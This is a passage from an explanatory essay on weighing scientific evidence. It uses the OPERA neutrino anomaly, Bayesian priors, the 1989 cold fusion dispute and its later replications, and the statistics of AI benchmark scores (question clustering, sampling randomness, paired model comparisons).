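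The first repetition of the measurement had the same fault as the original. CERN's normal pulses lasted 10.5 microseconds, so the team could not tell when any one neutrino had left and had to compare the overall pattern of departures with the pattern of arrivals. In October and November 2011, CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, and about 20 neutrinos again seemed to arrive early. The test ruled out one possible source of systematic error, as CERN (2011) announced, but the time signal still came through the same fibre connection.

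In February 2012, the team reported that an oscillator may have made the neutrinos look slower than they were, and that the connector on the fibre may have made them look faster. The corrected version of the paper by Adam and colleagues gives 6.5 ± 7.4 nanoseconds, with a systematic uncertainty of about 8. The correction moved the result by 54 nanoseconds, more than five times the original combined uncertainty.

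ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment, had measured seven neutrinos from the short pulses. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam*, found that the neutrinos arrived 0.3 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 9.0. The combined uncertainty is almost the same as for OPERA's 16,111 neutrinos, because the ICARUS team knew when each of the seven had left.

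ICARUS used its own fibre path, so it could expose a fault in OPERA's. But both experiments used the same satellite link to synchronise the clocks in Geneva and Italy, so even if ICARUS had also found neutrinos arriving 60 nanoseconds early, a fault in that link could have been the cause. Another check did not depend on the clocks. Theorists had argued that neutrinos faster than light should lose energy by producing pairs of electrons and positrons, and the ICARUS team found no such pairs. According to Antonello and colleagues, this means neutrinos could exceed the speed of light by at most 25 parts in a billion, a thousandth of the excess OPERA had reported.

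The OPERA team published its measurement without stating a prior and declined to interpret the result. They said they knew of no error that could explain it and asked for scrutiny. In June 2012, when four experiments had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light, CERN's research director Sergio Bertolucci called this "what we all expected deep down". He said this after the team had found the fault, and people remember their doubts selectively, so the quote may not reflect what physicists believed beforehand. The case is also famous because the sceptics were right. The same reasoning would have delayed acceptance of a surprising but correct result until someone had repeated the measurement with separate equipment.

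### Priors that nobody states

The physicists who doubted OPERA knew they were using outside knowledge, but an analyst can also use a prior without noticing it. In a 2012 article in *Epidemiology*, Gelman discussed a sociologist's claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In the survey behind the claim, 56% of the children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The sociologist reported a p-value below 0.02, but Gelman considers 0.2 more reasonable because the sociologist had several comparisons to choose from.

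With a flat prior, a p-value of 0.2 implies a 90% probability that attractive parents have more daughters. Gelman would not bet on that at 9 to 1. Under a flat prior, a 30-percentage-point difference in the share of daughters is as plausible as a 0.3-point difference, yet studies comparing births by ethnicity, mother's age and season have found differences of less than half a point. When he used a prior concentrated near zero, the probability fell to around 60%.

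Adding prior information weakens the conclusion because the survey could detect only large differences. Its standard error is about 6 points if the p-value is 0.2. The data are only 1.13 times as probable under a true difference of +0.3 points as under one of −0.3, so they provide little evidence about the direction of a small difference. The flat prior gives almost all its weight to large differences, for which the survey would have been informative. Under the same prior, a result one standard error above zero, which is typical of pure noise, gives an 84% probability that the effect is positive.

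A commenter on Gelman's blog asked what it means to disbelieve a probability that follows correctly from its assumptions. Gelman replied that he wouldn't bet on it, and that among many claims calculated this way, fewer than 90% would turn out true. The second answer is better because people can check it against later results, whether or not they share his opinions.

Another commenter questioned whether researchers should expect a new effect to resemble earlier ones. That assumption needs its own evidence. It is reasonable for sex ratios, which many researchers have measured, but weaker for a new teaching method, whose inventor may say that earlier methods were badly designed. Flat priors do little harm when the data are strong, as with the benchmark score in the first section. A penalty on extreme values in a curve-fitting program can also act as a prior, though people usually don't call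 it one.

Gelman extends the argument to analyses that use no Bayesian methods. Calculating significance is only arithmetic, but concluding from a significant result that the treatment works depends on how large an effect is plausible. In Gelman's example, an early-childhood programme in Jamaica appeared to raise adult earnings by 42%, with a 95% interval that he simplifies to 2–82%. A reader who takes 42% as the best estimate treats an effect of 82% as no less plausible than one of 2%.

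### What should authors publish?

Under Gelman's post on the sex ratio study, a commenter called Dan argued that researchers should publish only the likelihood (how probable the data are under each hypothesis) and leave the prior to the reader. In his view, a valid study gives everyone the same information, and letting priors determine the weight of the evidence invites confirmation bias. He calculated that the survey favoured a true difference of 1 point over one of 0.5 points by a ratio of only 1.1, so nobody had reason to change their mind much. Gelman replied that they didn't disagree much, since he had never proposed ignoring data.

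Likelihood ratios are also easy to combine. If two independent experiments each give a ratio of 10, together they give 100, whereas combining two published posteriors would count the prior twice. But Dan could calculate his ratio only because he had chosen two exact values to compare. To compare "no difference" with "some difference", an author must decide how likely each size of difference is under the second hypothesis, and that is a prior. Multiplying ratios also gives a misleading result if the experiments share a fault, as OPERA's two runs did.

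Gelman would rather the paper state and justify the prior, as part of a "paper trail" for every choice in the analysis. In his 2021 guidelines for reporting Bayesian analyses, John Kruschke likewise asks authors to justify the prior and include a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with other reasonable priors. The table shows this kind of analysis for the Jamaican result, using bell-curve priors. Gelman suggests the second as more plausible than a flat prior, and the third as one somebody might choose to "stack the deck".

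| Prior for the effect on earnings | Estimate | 95% credible interval | Probability that the effect is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 42% | 2% to 82% | 98% |
| Average 0%, standard deviation 10 points | 8% | −9% to 26% | 82% |
| Average 20%, standard deviation 10 points | 24% | 7% to 42% | 99.7% |

Gelman notes that even the stacked prior lowers the estimate from an implausible 42%. But it also makes a positive effect look more certain than the flat prior does.

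Jon Baron, who took part in the discussion, worried that researchers are usually too optimistic about earlier evidence. He asked what would happen if an enthusiast assumed an effect of 30% and then measured 25%. Suppose the enthusiast's prior has a standard deviation of 10 points and the new study is as imprecise as the Jamaican one. The study alone gives an interval of about −15% to 65%, which includes zero. Combining it with the prior gives 11% to 47%, which excludes zero. The result now looks like proof of an effect, but almost all the support for it comes from the prior.

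Gelman replied that readers can see the 30% in the paper and challenge it. Baron doubted that they would, since people who already believe in such programmes would consider the prior fully justified. A sensitivity analysis helps here only if it includes a sceptic's prior as well as several versions of the enthusiast's. Another commenter, writing about expert witnesses, said that classical methods appeal because they seem to show the data "without your finger on the scale".

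Supporters of error rates, such as Neyman, would leave priors out of the report. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim has support only if it has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. People can check an error rate without agreeing on what was plausible beforehand. R. A. Fisher, who developed much of modern significance testing, accepted Bayesian calculations only where the prior came from observed frequencies, according to the encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of*. That would allow a prior that a rock is radioactive if half the rocks in its district are known to be, but not a prior that neutrinos can travel faster than light.

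How often a positive result is right depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true, as well as on the method's error rates. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, with a method that detects 95% of true effects and gives false alarms for 5% of the others. They will get about 59 positive results, of which only 9 or 10 will be correct. Mayo objects that the share of true hypotheses in a field is not the probability that any one of them is true, because a scientific hypothesis isn't drawn at random from a pool. This objection is fair for a single theory, but it doesn't help a reader decide how many of the 59 results to believe.

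Robert Matthews and Leonhard Held have developed Good's idea of working backwards. They calculate the prior that a sceptic would need in order to stay unconvinced, and readers then judge whether that prior is reasonable. The sceptic's prior is a bell curve centred on zero, just narrow enough for the 95% credible interval to touch zero. If the published 95% interval runs from L to U and both are positive, 95% of the sceptic's prior lies within this distance of zero:

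(U − L)² / (4 × √(U × L))

For the Jamaican result, L is 2 and U is 82, which gives 125 percentage points. Even someone who thought the programme might double earnings or wipe them out could remain unconvinced, so the result is very weak evidence. For OPERA's original result, the formula gives about 7 nanoseconds, so to remain unconvinced, a sceptic had to believe beforehand that any difference was probably smaller than that. The supernova limit, if it applied at OPERA's energies, corresponds to about 0.005 nanoseconds over the same distance, so that belief was easy to defend.

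Authors who use this method do not have to choose a prior, but readers still have to judge one, and they may disagree about whether 7 nanoseconds is reasonable. The formula also assumes that the published interval is correct. OPERA's sceptics were right because of a bad connection, which the calculation does not account for.

### When expectations get into the data

The reasoning so far assumes that the scientists' expectations did not affect how they recorded and analysed the data. If their expectations influenced the measurement, a reader who then applies a prior counts the same belief twice. Lindstrom's mentor was warning against this when he told Lindstrom to believe his data.

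The usual example is the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan measured it with oil drops in the 1910s and got a value about 0.6% too low, mainly because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. In a 1974 speech at Caltech, the physicist Richard Feynman said that later results had risen gradually instead of going straight to the correct value. He blamed the same stopping bias that the Einstein and de Haas experiment illustrates. His account was a story told to graduating students rather than a study of laboratory notebooks, so it is better evidence of how the bias could work than of how often it happened.

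Suppose the true value is 2 standard errors above the accepted one, and several laboratories make unbiased measurements of it. If they discard every result more than 2 standard errors above the accepted value, the remaining results would average only 1.2 standard errors above it. Discarding those results would remove 40% of the correction, even though nobody altered a measurement.

Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the answer until scientists have settled on their methods. For example, they might add a secret number to the data and remove it only at the end. The OPERA team did something similar by first analysing their data with an outdated set-up from 2006 that lacked several important corrections, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. This number was obviously wrong, and nobody could tell from it whether the final answer would be zero. Once the team had calibrated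 everything, they applied corrections totalling −987.8 nanoseconds and got 60.7 nanoseconds.

Blinding kept the team from adjusting the analysis towards the speed of light, but it could not reveal a bad fibre connection. They found the fault because the result was so hard to believe that they kept looking. Bayes' rule supports the extra effort, since a surprising result makes a fault more probable. But if scientists search harder only after a surprise, faults that push a result towards the expected value will go unnoticed. A team can reduce this problem by choosing and completing its checks before it unblinds the result. If it continues checking afterwards, it can publish a list of the later checks so that readers know which ones the result prompted.

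## What does the cold fusion dispute show?

Cold fusion is the best known of the three claims that Lindstrom criticised. On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a small glass cell near room temperature. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases millions of times more energy per reaction than any chemical process. It normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other.

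### What Fleischmann and Pons reported

The cell contained heavy water, in which deuterium (a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron) replaces ordinary hydrogen. An electric current split the water, and some of the deuterium entered the negative electrode, which was made of palladium. Fleischmann and Pons (1989), in *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, estimated that matching the palladium's effect on the deuterium by ordinary compression would take more than 10²⁶ atmospheres. They asked whether deuterium nuclei might fuse under these conditions, and offered four kinds of evidence.

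| Evidence | Reported size | Stated uncertainty | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess heat | 1.75 watts from a 4 mm rod, more at higher current | None | No cell with ordinary water |
| Neutrons | 40,000 a second from a 4 mm rod | None | Background 50 m away |
| Gamma rays | A peak near 2.2 MeV | None | A water bath or sink 5 to 10 m away |
| Tritium | 10,000 to 20,000 atoms a second | The range only | A cell with a platinum electrode |

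"Excess" heat is heat beyond the electrical energy that remains after splitting the water. The largest excess in the paper is 26.8 watts, for a rod 10 cm long. Fleischmann and Pons measured a rod only 1.25 cm long and multiplied the result by eight, which also multiplied any error by eight. Their table's entry for a palladium cube is "WARNING! IGNITION?" instead of a number, because part of the electrode had melted and the cell was destroyed. They considered it "inconceivable" that anything but a nuclear process could produce so much heat.

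Random error was probably not the main weakness of the neutron count. Fleischmann and Pons estimated that their instrument registered about one neutron in 400,000, so 40,000 neutrons a second would give about 17,000 counts in their 50-hour run, with a random error of about 1%. An error in the estimated efficiency could have mattered far more, as could a difference in background between the cell and the place 50 metres away where they measured it.

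The tritium has a simpler explanation than fusion. Heavy water contains some tritium, and electrolysis concentrates it because the lighter forms of hydrogen leave more readily. An expert panel reporting to the US Department of Energy considered the reported tritium consistent with this (Energy Research Advisory Board, *Cold Fusion Research*, 1989). Fleischmann and Pons had seen little build-up in their platinum cell, but the small excess they reported was weak evidence for fusion.

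They also published a list of corrections. One reduced the maximum on the gamma-ray graph's scale from 25,000 counts to 1,000. Another cut a projected energy output from 1,224% of the break-even level to 308%.

### How many neutrons should one watt produce?

When two deuterium nuclei fuse, one of two reactions nearly always follows, and the two are about equally common. The first produces helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV). The second produces tritium and a proton and releases 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt is one joule a second, so it requires

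1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions a second

Half of these produce a neutron, which makes about 0.9 × 10¹², or nearly a million million neutrons a second.

The 1.75 watts would therefore need about 1.5 × 10¹² neutrons a second. Fleischmann and Pons reported 40,000 a second from a rod of the same size at the same current, too few by a factor of nearly 40 million. (The panel put the factor at a billion, which roughly fits the largest heat output.) 40,000 neutrons a second correspond to only about 0.05 millionths of a watt.

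Fleischmann and Pons knew about this gap and concluded that an unknown nuclear process produced most of the heat. The neutrons and tritium they reported, even if real, therefore could not confirm the heat measurement.

The panel pointed out that even if the second reaction had produced nearly all the heat, its tritium nuclei would have hit other deuterium nuclei and released neutrons. The lowest of the panel's estimates for this works out at more than 20 million neutrons a second for each watt.

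A third, very rare reaction produces helium-4 and a 23.85 MeV gamma ray. Some theorists proposed that this reaction dominated inside palladium and that the metal absorbed the energy as heat. The panel replied that this would require enhancing the reaction by a factor of more than 10¹³ and would still produce some detectable radiation.

### The gamma-ray peak

Neutrons from the cell should slow down in the surrounding water until hydrogen nuclei capture them. Each capture emits a gamma ray of 2.22 MeV, so a peak at that energy would be good evidence of neutrons. Richard Petrasso and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that the published peak could not have come from these gamma rays. *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates* (Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues, 1989), which Petrasso co-wrote, summarises their reasons.

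The peak was only about 2.5% wide, too narrow for the type of detector used in Utah, which blurs a gamma ray of this energy by 4% to 5%. The spectrum also lacked a clear edge at 1.99 MeV, the most energy a gamma ray can leave behind when it bounces off an electron in the detector and escapes. The MIT group saw this edge when they put a neutron source in water. Natural radioactivity also produces gamma rays close to 2.2 MeV, so the background should have been about as high as the peak.

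Fleischmann and Pons responded with a fuller spectrum from a cell that they said was producing 1.7 to 1.8 watts of excess heat. The peak was now at 2.496 MeV, and they could not identify the reaction behind it. Petrasso's group replied that Fleischmann and Pons had mislabelled a familiar line from thallium-208. On the corrected energy scale, the peak was at about 2.8 MeV, and the group suspected that a fault in the analyser had caused it.

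The fuller spectrum also showed no visible difference at 2.22 MeV between the readings over the cell and those 5 metres away. The MIT group knew from their own neutron source how many gamma rays to expect, so they could convert this into an upper limit of about 400 neutrons a second, a hundredth of what Fleischmann and Pons had reported. Because the argument used the Utah data, it did not depend on anyone repeating the experiment.

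### What could the replications detect?

The MIT group also built its own cells, in two rounds. The table compares the smallest signals the group said it could detect with the signals its cells should have produced, given their size, if the Utah figures were right. The last row is based on the assumption that the number of neutrons is proportional to the volume of palladium.

| Test | Smallest detectable signal | Expected signal |
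|---|---|---|
| Heat, first round | 0.3 watts | at least 1.1 watts |
| Neutrons, first round | 19 a second | 26,000 a second |
| Heat, second round | 0.04 watts | 0.08 watts |
| Neutrons, second round | about 60 a second | about 2,300 a second |

They found nothing in any of these tests. The neutron limits are conservative because they are set at the source strength that would double the background count. An eight-hour count could detect a source about a quarter as strong, by Currie's definition of the detection limit (the smallest signal that a method would rarely miss).

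The second heat test is weaker, since the expected signal was only twice the sensitivity. As water left the cell, the heater power drifted, and the group fitted a straight line to the drift and subtracted it. That subtraction could also have removed slowly growing excess heat. A direct comparison with an ordinary-water cell showed no difference above 0.04 watts, but it covered only about an hour.

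The other tests differed widely in sensitivity. The search for helium-4 in the escaping gas would have missed fusion at up to 28 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium. That is more than Fleischmann and Pons had ever claimed, so the search excluded none of their results. Measuring helium trapped in the metal gave a much lower limit, a few millionths of a watt per cubic centimetre. Tritium in the heavy-water cell rose from 101 ± 11 to 138 ± 16 decays per minute per millilitre. If these are standard errors, the increase is 37 ± 19, which could be explained by chance or by ordinary concentration of tritium already in the water.

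The panel collected results from other laboratories. At Harwell in Britain, 11 heavy-water cells ran for up to 33 days, alongside 14 controls, without excess heat. A group at Caltech found no excess heat in five cells. The group also melted palladium electrodes and found no helium above 8 × 10¹¹ atoms per cubic centimetre. One watt of fusion for an hour would leave more than a thousand times as much, even if every fusion reaction followed the rare helium-4 route.

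Steven Jones of Brigham Young University made a smaller claim that required better detectors. He reported neutrons without heat, at a rate about a trillion times too low to produce a watt. Nature (1989) gave his result as 170 ± 23 counts, so readers had a figure for the random error, but the panel thought the evidence was weaker than it looked because the peak appeared in one of several runs and at one of many possible energies. The number of neutrons from cosmic rays can also vary by 20% with air pressure or solar activity.

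Albagli and colleagues acknowledged that the MIT detectors could not test this claim. A Yale and Brookhaven group was able to test it and set an upper limit of about one-eighth of Jones's average rate.

Another team took detectors to Pons's laboratory. *Limits on the emission of neutrons, γ-rays, electrons and protons* (1990) describes how they looked for the 2.22 MeV gamma rays that hydrogen in the water bath emits when it captures neutrons. They calculated that the hydrogen would capture 62% of the neutrons from one of the cells. According to the panel, they monitored the cells for 67 hours and set a limit of one neutron a second from any cell. This rules out 40,000 a second from those cells during those hours. If none of the cells was producing excess heat at the time, we learn little from this limit about cells that do.

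### Why was the heat harder to settle?

All the nuclear tests look for known reactions. They would miss an unknown process that made heat but no radiation, and only heat measurements could reveal it.

Fleischmann and Pons assumed that the deuterium and oxygen left the cell without recombining into water. Recombination releases heat, and the MIT group calculated how much. In seven of the nine results for rods, the claimed excess was smaller than the heat complete recombination would have produced. The two exceptions were the 1.75 watts, where complete recombination would have produced 1.2 watts, and the 26.8 watts scaled up from the short rod.

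This shows that recombination could explain most of the table, but not that it happened. Fleischmann and Pons reported that they had to replace water at the rate expected if there were no recombination. They gave no figures for this, so readers could not judge how much recombination the check might have missed.

By November 1989, the panel had found five groups with published or submitted reports of excess heat and 13 that had found none. The positive groups mostly reported excesses of 5% to 30%. They used palladium from several sources and a wide range of currents, and the panel found no clear difference in materials or conditions between them and the groups that found no excess heat. Panel members visited several laboratories but never saw a cell that was said to be producing excess heat at the time.

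The panel reached several separate conclusions:

- The heat measurements were not convincing evidence of a useful energy source.
- No experiment had convincingly linked the heat to a nuclear process.
- The evidence for a new nuclear process was "not persuasive".
- Fusion of this kind would contradict half a century of nuclear physics.

The last point was in effect the panel's prior. Deuterium nuclei are at least 0.17 nanometres apart in palladium, farther than the 0.074 nanometres in deuterium gas, which doesn't fuse. To match the reported observations, fusion would have to happen 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ times faster than theory predicts.

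The panel also admitted that it could not explain some reported bursts of heat, and that nobody could yet prove or disprove every claim. It opposed special funding or a research centre, but was sympathetic to "modest support" for careful experiments. It asked researchers to use closed cells, in which all the gas recombines and the heat stays inside, and to look for heat and fusion products in the same cell.

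Four outside scientists who later reviewed the Utah research found evidence of excess heat but no proof that it came from fusion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*.

### Were the early tests really replications?

Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that scientists dismissed cold fusion too quickly and for poor reasons. Messinger and Metzler belong to an MIT team in a government-funded programme on the subject, and all three acknowledge that they are not detached observers. They accept that Fleischmann and Pons "did blunder" over the gamma-ray spectrum. They mainly object to what critics inferred from negative results.

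Defenders of cold fusion point out that the original paper omitted or was vague about important details, such as how to prepare the palladium and load it with deuterium. Most groups in 1989 improvised, so a failure to find the effect could mean either that it was not real or that they had not created the right conditions. Later researchers reported that excess heat appears only when there are at least 0.85 deuterium atoms for every palladium atom. The MIT group had reached about 0.75.

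The MIT physicist Peter Hagelstein recalls Fleischmann and Pons saying in 1989 that only 10% to 20% of their electrodes worked, and objects that the MIT group tested just one. His count leaves out the group's first round, which used several more, but his statistical point is sound. If 15% of electrodes work, a single test will fail 85% of the time, and a laboratory needs 19 independent tests for a 95% chance of at least one success. The original paper gives no hint of this failure rate, and every rod in its table shows excess heat.

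In the panel's table, the six groups that reported negative results and stated how many cells they ran had about 50 cells in total. If each cell had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be only about a 1 in 200 chance of all 50 failing. However, the tests may not have been independent. If high loading is essential and none of the groups achieved it, all the cells would fail for the same reason.

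Sceptics can reply that the groups reporting success in 1989 also lacked the full protocol, so if heat from improvised cells supports the claim, its absence must count against it. They can also argue that some tests needed no protocol, including the analysis of the Utah spectrum and the measurements in Pons's laboratory. The panel adds that when groups with positive results sent complete cells or materials to other laboratories, those laboratories usually found no excess heat.

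Messinger and colleagues cite the electrochemist Michael McKubre, who knew of only one exact replication, by Lonchampt and colleagues in 1996. Lonchampt's group reported excess heat of up to 5% below 70°C, about 10% from there up to 99°C, and as much as 150% at boiling, with a maximum error of 1% of the input power. This is one of the better results in favour of the heat claim. But an exact replication would share any fault in the original calorimeter, the apparatus that measures the heat, so using a different kind of calorimeter would test the claim better, even though it would replicate the experiment less closely.

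The loading threshold at least makes the claim testable. Without such a condition, as the panel wrote, "any good experiment that fails to find cold fusion can be discounted".

### Absence of evidence

Messinger and colleagues' second complaint is that the panel found "no convincing evidence for a yes", when it should have asked whether there was convincing evidence for a no. They compare this with a criminal trial, where failing to prove someone innocent is very different from proving them guilty.

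How strongly a negative result counts against an effect depends on how probable that result would be if the effect were real. If the effect is real but an electrode has only a 15% chance of working, a test of one electrode will be negative 85% of the time. The likelihood ratio against the effect is then only 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2, so the test hardly changes anyone's opinion. If the claim is 40,000 neutrons a second and the detector can register 60 a second, a negative result would be almost impossible were the claim true of the cell tested, so it is strong evidence against the claim.

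The complaint is therefore somewhat justified for heat but barely justified for neutrons at the reported rate. The panel did not mistake "not convincing" for "disproved". It stated in its report that the evidence could not settle every claim, and Messinger and colleagues themselves describe its conclusions as "not entirely dismissive".

Their proposed standard is also very hard to meet. No set of experiments could show that there is no effect of any size, in any metal, under any conditions. Experiments can only exclude effects above a stated size in stated circumstances, so a panel that had to rule out every possible effect would never finish. In the trial analogy, cold fusion is the defendant and should be acquitted if there is doubt. A physicist would reply that the claim that cold fusion occurs needs proof.

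### The cost of a wrong dismissal

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists should consider the consequences of being wrong when they decide how much evidence is enough. Philosophers call this inductive risk. In one of her examples, emergency doctors accept many false alarms for heart attacks because missing a real one could kill the patient. Messinger and colleagues apply this to cold fusion. Wrongly dismissing it could have deprived the world of a source of clean energy. They say neither the panel nor the editors of *Nature* considered that consequence.

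Suppose a working form of cold fusion would be worth a trillion dollars, and a $10 million research programme would certainly settle whether it exists. The programme is worth its cost if the probability that cold fusion works is above 1 in 100,000, so a physicist could think the claim almost certainly false and still support the programme.

The calculation is about what to fund, and a larger potential benefit doesn't make fusion more probable. Worledge (1990), in *Technical Status of Cold Fusion*, made a similar distinction. He wanted the evidence to accumulate without prejudice, but noted that people have to decide on funding long before the outcome is known.

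A sceptic can answer that even a very large prize is worth little if its probability is low enough. At one in a billion, the same programme would be worth only $1,000. But such a low figure requires great confidence in the theory, and as Ord and colleagues warned, the chance that an argument is flawed may be much larger than the probability it produces. Funders also can't pay for every unlikely proposal that promises enormous benefits.

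Governments and universities tested the possibility in 1989. The panel estimated that Americans had already spent several tens of millions of dollars on cold fusion experiments. The Department of Energy's own laboratories spent about $1 million a month for three or four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*. The "modest support" the panel favoured is close to what Douglas's principle, applied cautiously, would recommend, though the panel did not present it in those terms.

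Messinger and colleagues are more persuasive about ridicule. In 1990, David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, asked whether "unrestrained mockery" would have finished cold fusion sooner. If researchers risk their careers by testing a claim, fewer of them will test it, and the lack of later evidence counts less against it. A second Department of Energy review, in 2004, was much less hostile than the subject's reputation would suggest. According to Messinger and colleagues, a third of its 18 reviewers were at least "somewhat convinced" by the evidence for nuclear reactions at low energies.

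But Messinger and colleagues go further and say there is a "high probability" that critics dismissed interesting new science. They rely partly on the favourable opinions of outsiders who examined the research, and on recent interest from investors and governments. These may be good reasons to look again, but they don't show what the measurements would reveal.

### What has the newer research found?

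In 2015, Google began funding a programme to re-examine cold fusion, with about 12 projects and 30 researchers. Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues reported on it in *Nature* in 2019. Messinger and colleagues quote them as having found no evidence of the claimed effects that ordinary causes could not explain.

They also described how hard it was to create the conditions that supporters consider necessary, so they thought the rejection of cold fusion in 1989 was "perhaps premature". The programme found nothing to support the original claim. Its results are evidence against an effect that appears easily in the conditions they achieved, but don't rule out one that needs conditions they could not reach. Messinger and colleagues object that even this programme called its experiments replications, although nobody had a complete protocol to follow.

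In 2025, Chen, Maiwald and colleagues from the same research group published an experiment in *Nature* that did produce fusion. They fired deuterium ions at a palladium target and used an electrochemical cell to load more deuterium into the metal. The loading increased the rate of fusion by 15%, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points.

The 15% increase supports the claim that electrochemical loading can change how often fusion happens in a metal under bombardment. It doesn't support fusion without bombardment, because the energy to overcome the repulsion between nuclei came from accelerating the ions. In the measurements the panel cites, one of the two common fusion reactions becomes about 175,000 times more probable as the energy of the deuterium nuclei rises from 2,700 to 100,000 electronvolts. Cold fusion supposedly happens at a few electronvolts. The increase is also tiny compared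 with the factor of at least 10⁴⁰ that the 1989 claims require, and the experiment did not reproduce the excess heat.

ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk research, acknowledged in 2021 that cold fusion research still had no widely accepted experiment that others could repeat on demand. It later provided about $10 million for eight projects, and prioritized detecting neutrons, gamma rays and charged particles over measuring heat. Messinger and colleagues support this choice, because excess heat alone does not show that a reaction is nuclear.

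## How precise is an AI benchmark score?

Before reporting a result, a physicist looking for neutrons from a cold fusion cell has to estimate how many the detector misses. AI testing looks simpler, because a benchmark has a fixed list of questions and the tester can usually tell whether an answer is right. The tester can then calculate the score's random error in one line of arithmetic. But Miller complained in 2024 that developers commonly printed the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance.

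His proposal uses the first section's assumption that the questions are drawn at random from a much larger pool. The standard error of a score s on n questions is then √(s(1 − s)/n). Much of his paper covers cases where this formula is wrong or wasteful.

### Luck in the questions and in the answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Miller splits the score on each question into the model's average over many attempts and a random part that changes every time. The variance of the whole score, which is the square of its standard error, is

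(variance between questions + average variance within a question) ÷ number of questions

Adding questions reduces all of the variance in the score. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the part that comes from variance within questions. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, which corresponds to a 42% reduction in the standard error.

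Testers sometimes try to remove the randomness by lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how often it picks less probable words. At zero it always picks the most probable one. Suppose the questions in the example are true-or-false with one-word answers. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance at the normal setting was above 50%, and always gets it wrong otherwise. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is the same as for a single run at the normal setting. Repeated runs would agree perfectly, but the score would be no more precise. In another of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. He advises testers to leave the temperature alone unless they want to study the model at the new setting.

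### Related questions

DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage give less information than ten questions about ten different passages.

Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors. For every pair of questions about the same passage, the tester multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average and adds the product to the variance. If the model tends to succeed or fail on both together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. For an Anthropic model on DROP, it grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones. The standard error grew by a factor of 1.9 on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, but only 1.1 on another reading test.

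Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly the ordinary interval can fail, using a benchmark that generates many versions of a school maths problem from each of 250 templates. A small maths model answered the problems. Qiu then drew sets of 100 problems from either many templates or few, and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Templates × versions of each | Standard error of the score | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage after resampling whole templates |
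|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row, while the true standard error more than tripled. The last column shows a correction closely related to Miller's. It works well with 50 templates but not with 10, which are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ.

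Qiu proposes estimating that difference from earlier results. The tester multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of problems per template and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between templates. Pilot data gave a ρ of 0.74, so with 10 problems per template the factor is 2.77. This raises the standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2.

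The value of ρ, the share of variance that lies between groups of related tasks, varies greatly between benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and for a typical AI system only about 3% of the variance lies between projects. Forty tasks from two projects therefore give about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. The ρ of 0.74 comes from one small model, so a tester with a different model should estimate it again.

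### Comparing two models

Suppose model A gets 80% and model B gets 84% on the same 500 questions, with standard errors of 1.8 and 1.6 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.8² + 1.6²), or 2.4 points. The 95% interval for B's lead is 4 ± 4.8 points, which includes zero.

But the scores are related, because both models answered the same questions. If the benchmark happened to contain unusually hard ones, both scores would have dropped, and the difference between them would have changed much less. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which takes this into account:

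standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. If r is 0.6, the standard error falls to 1.5 points and the interval becomes 4 ± 3.0, which excludes zero. The following counts give a correlation of exactly 0.6.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 380 | 20 |
| A wrong | 40 | 60 |

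The 440 questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better. Of the other 60, B alone gets 40 right and A alone gets 20. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur a little more than 1% of the time.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks. In this example, a correlation of 0.3 gives a margin of error of 4.0 points, and the interval barely excludes zero. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the margin to 2.6 points. To judge how convincing the lead is, a reader needs either the correlation or the results for each question, in addition to the two published scores.

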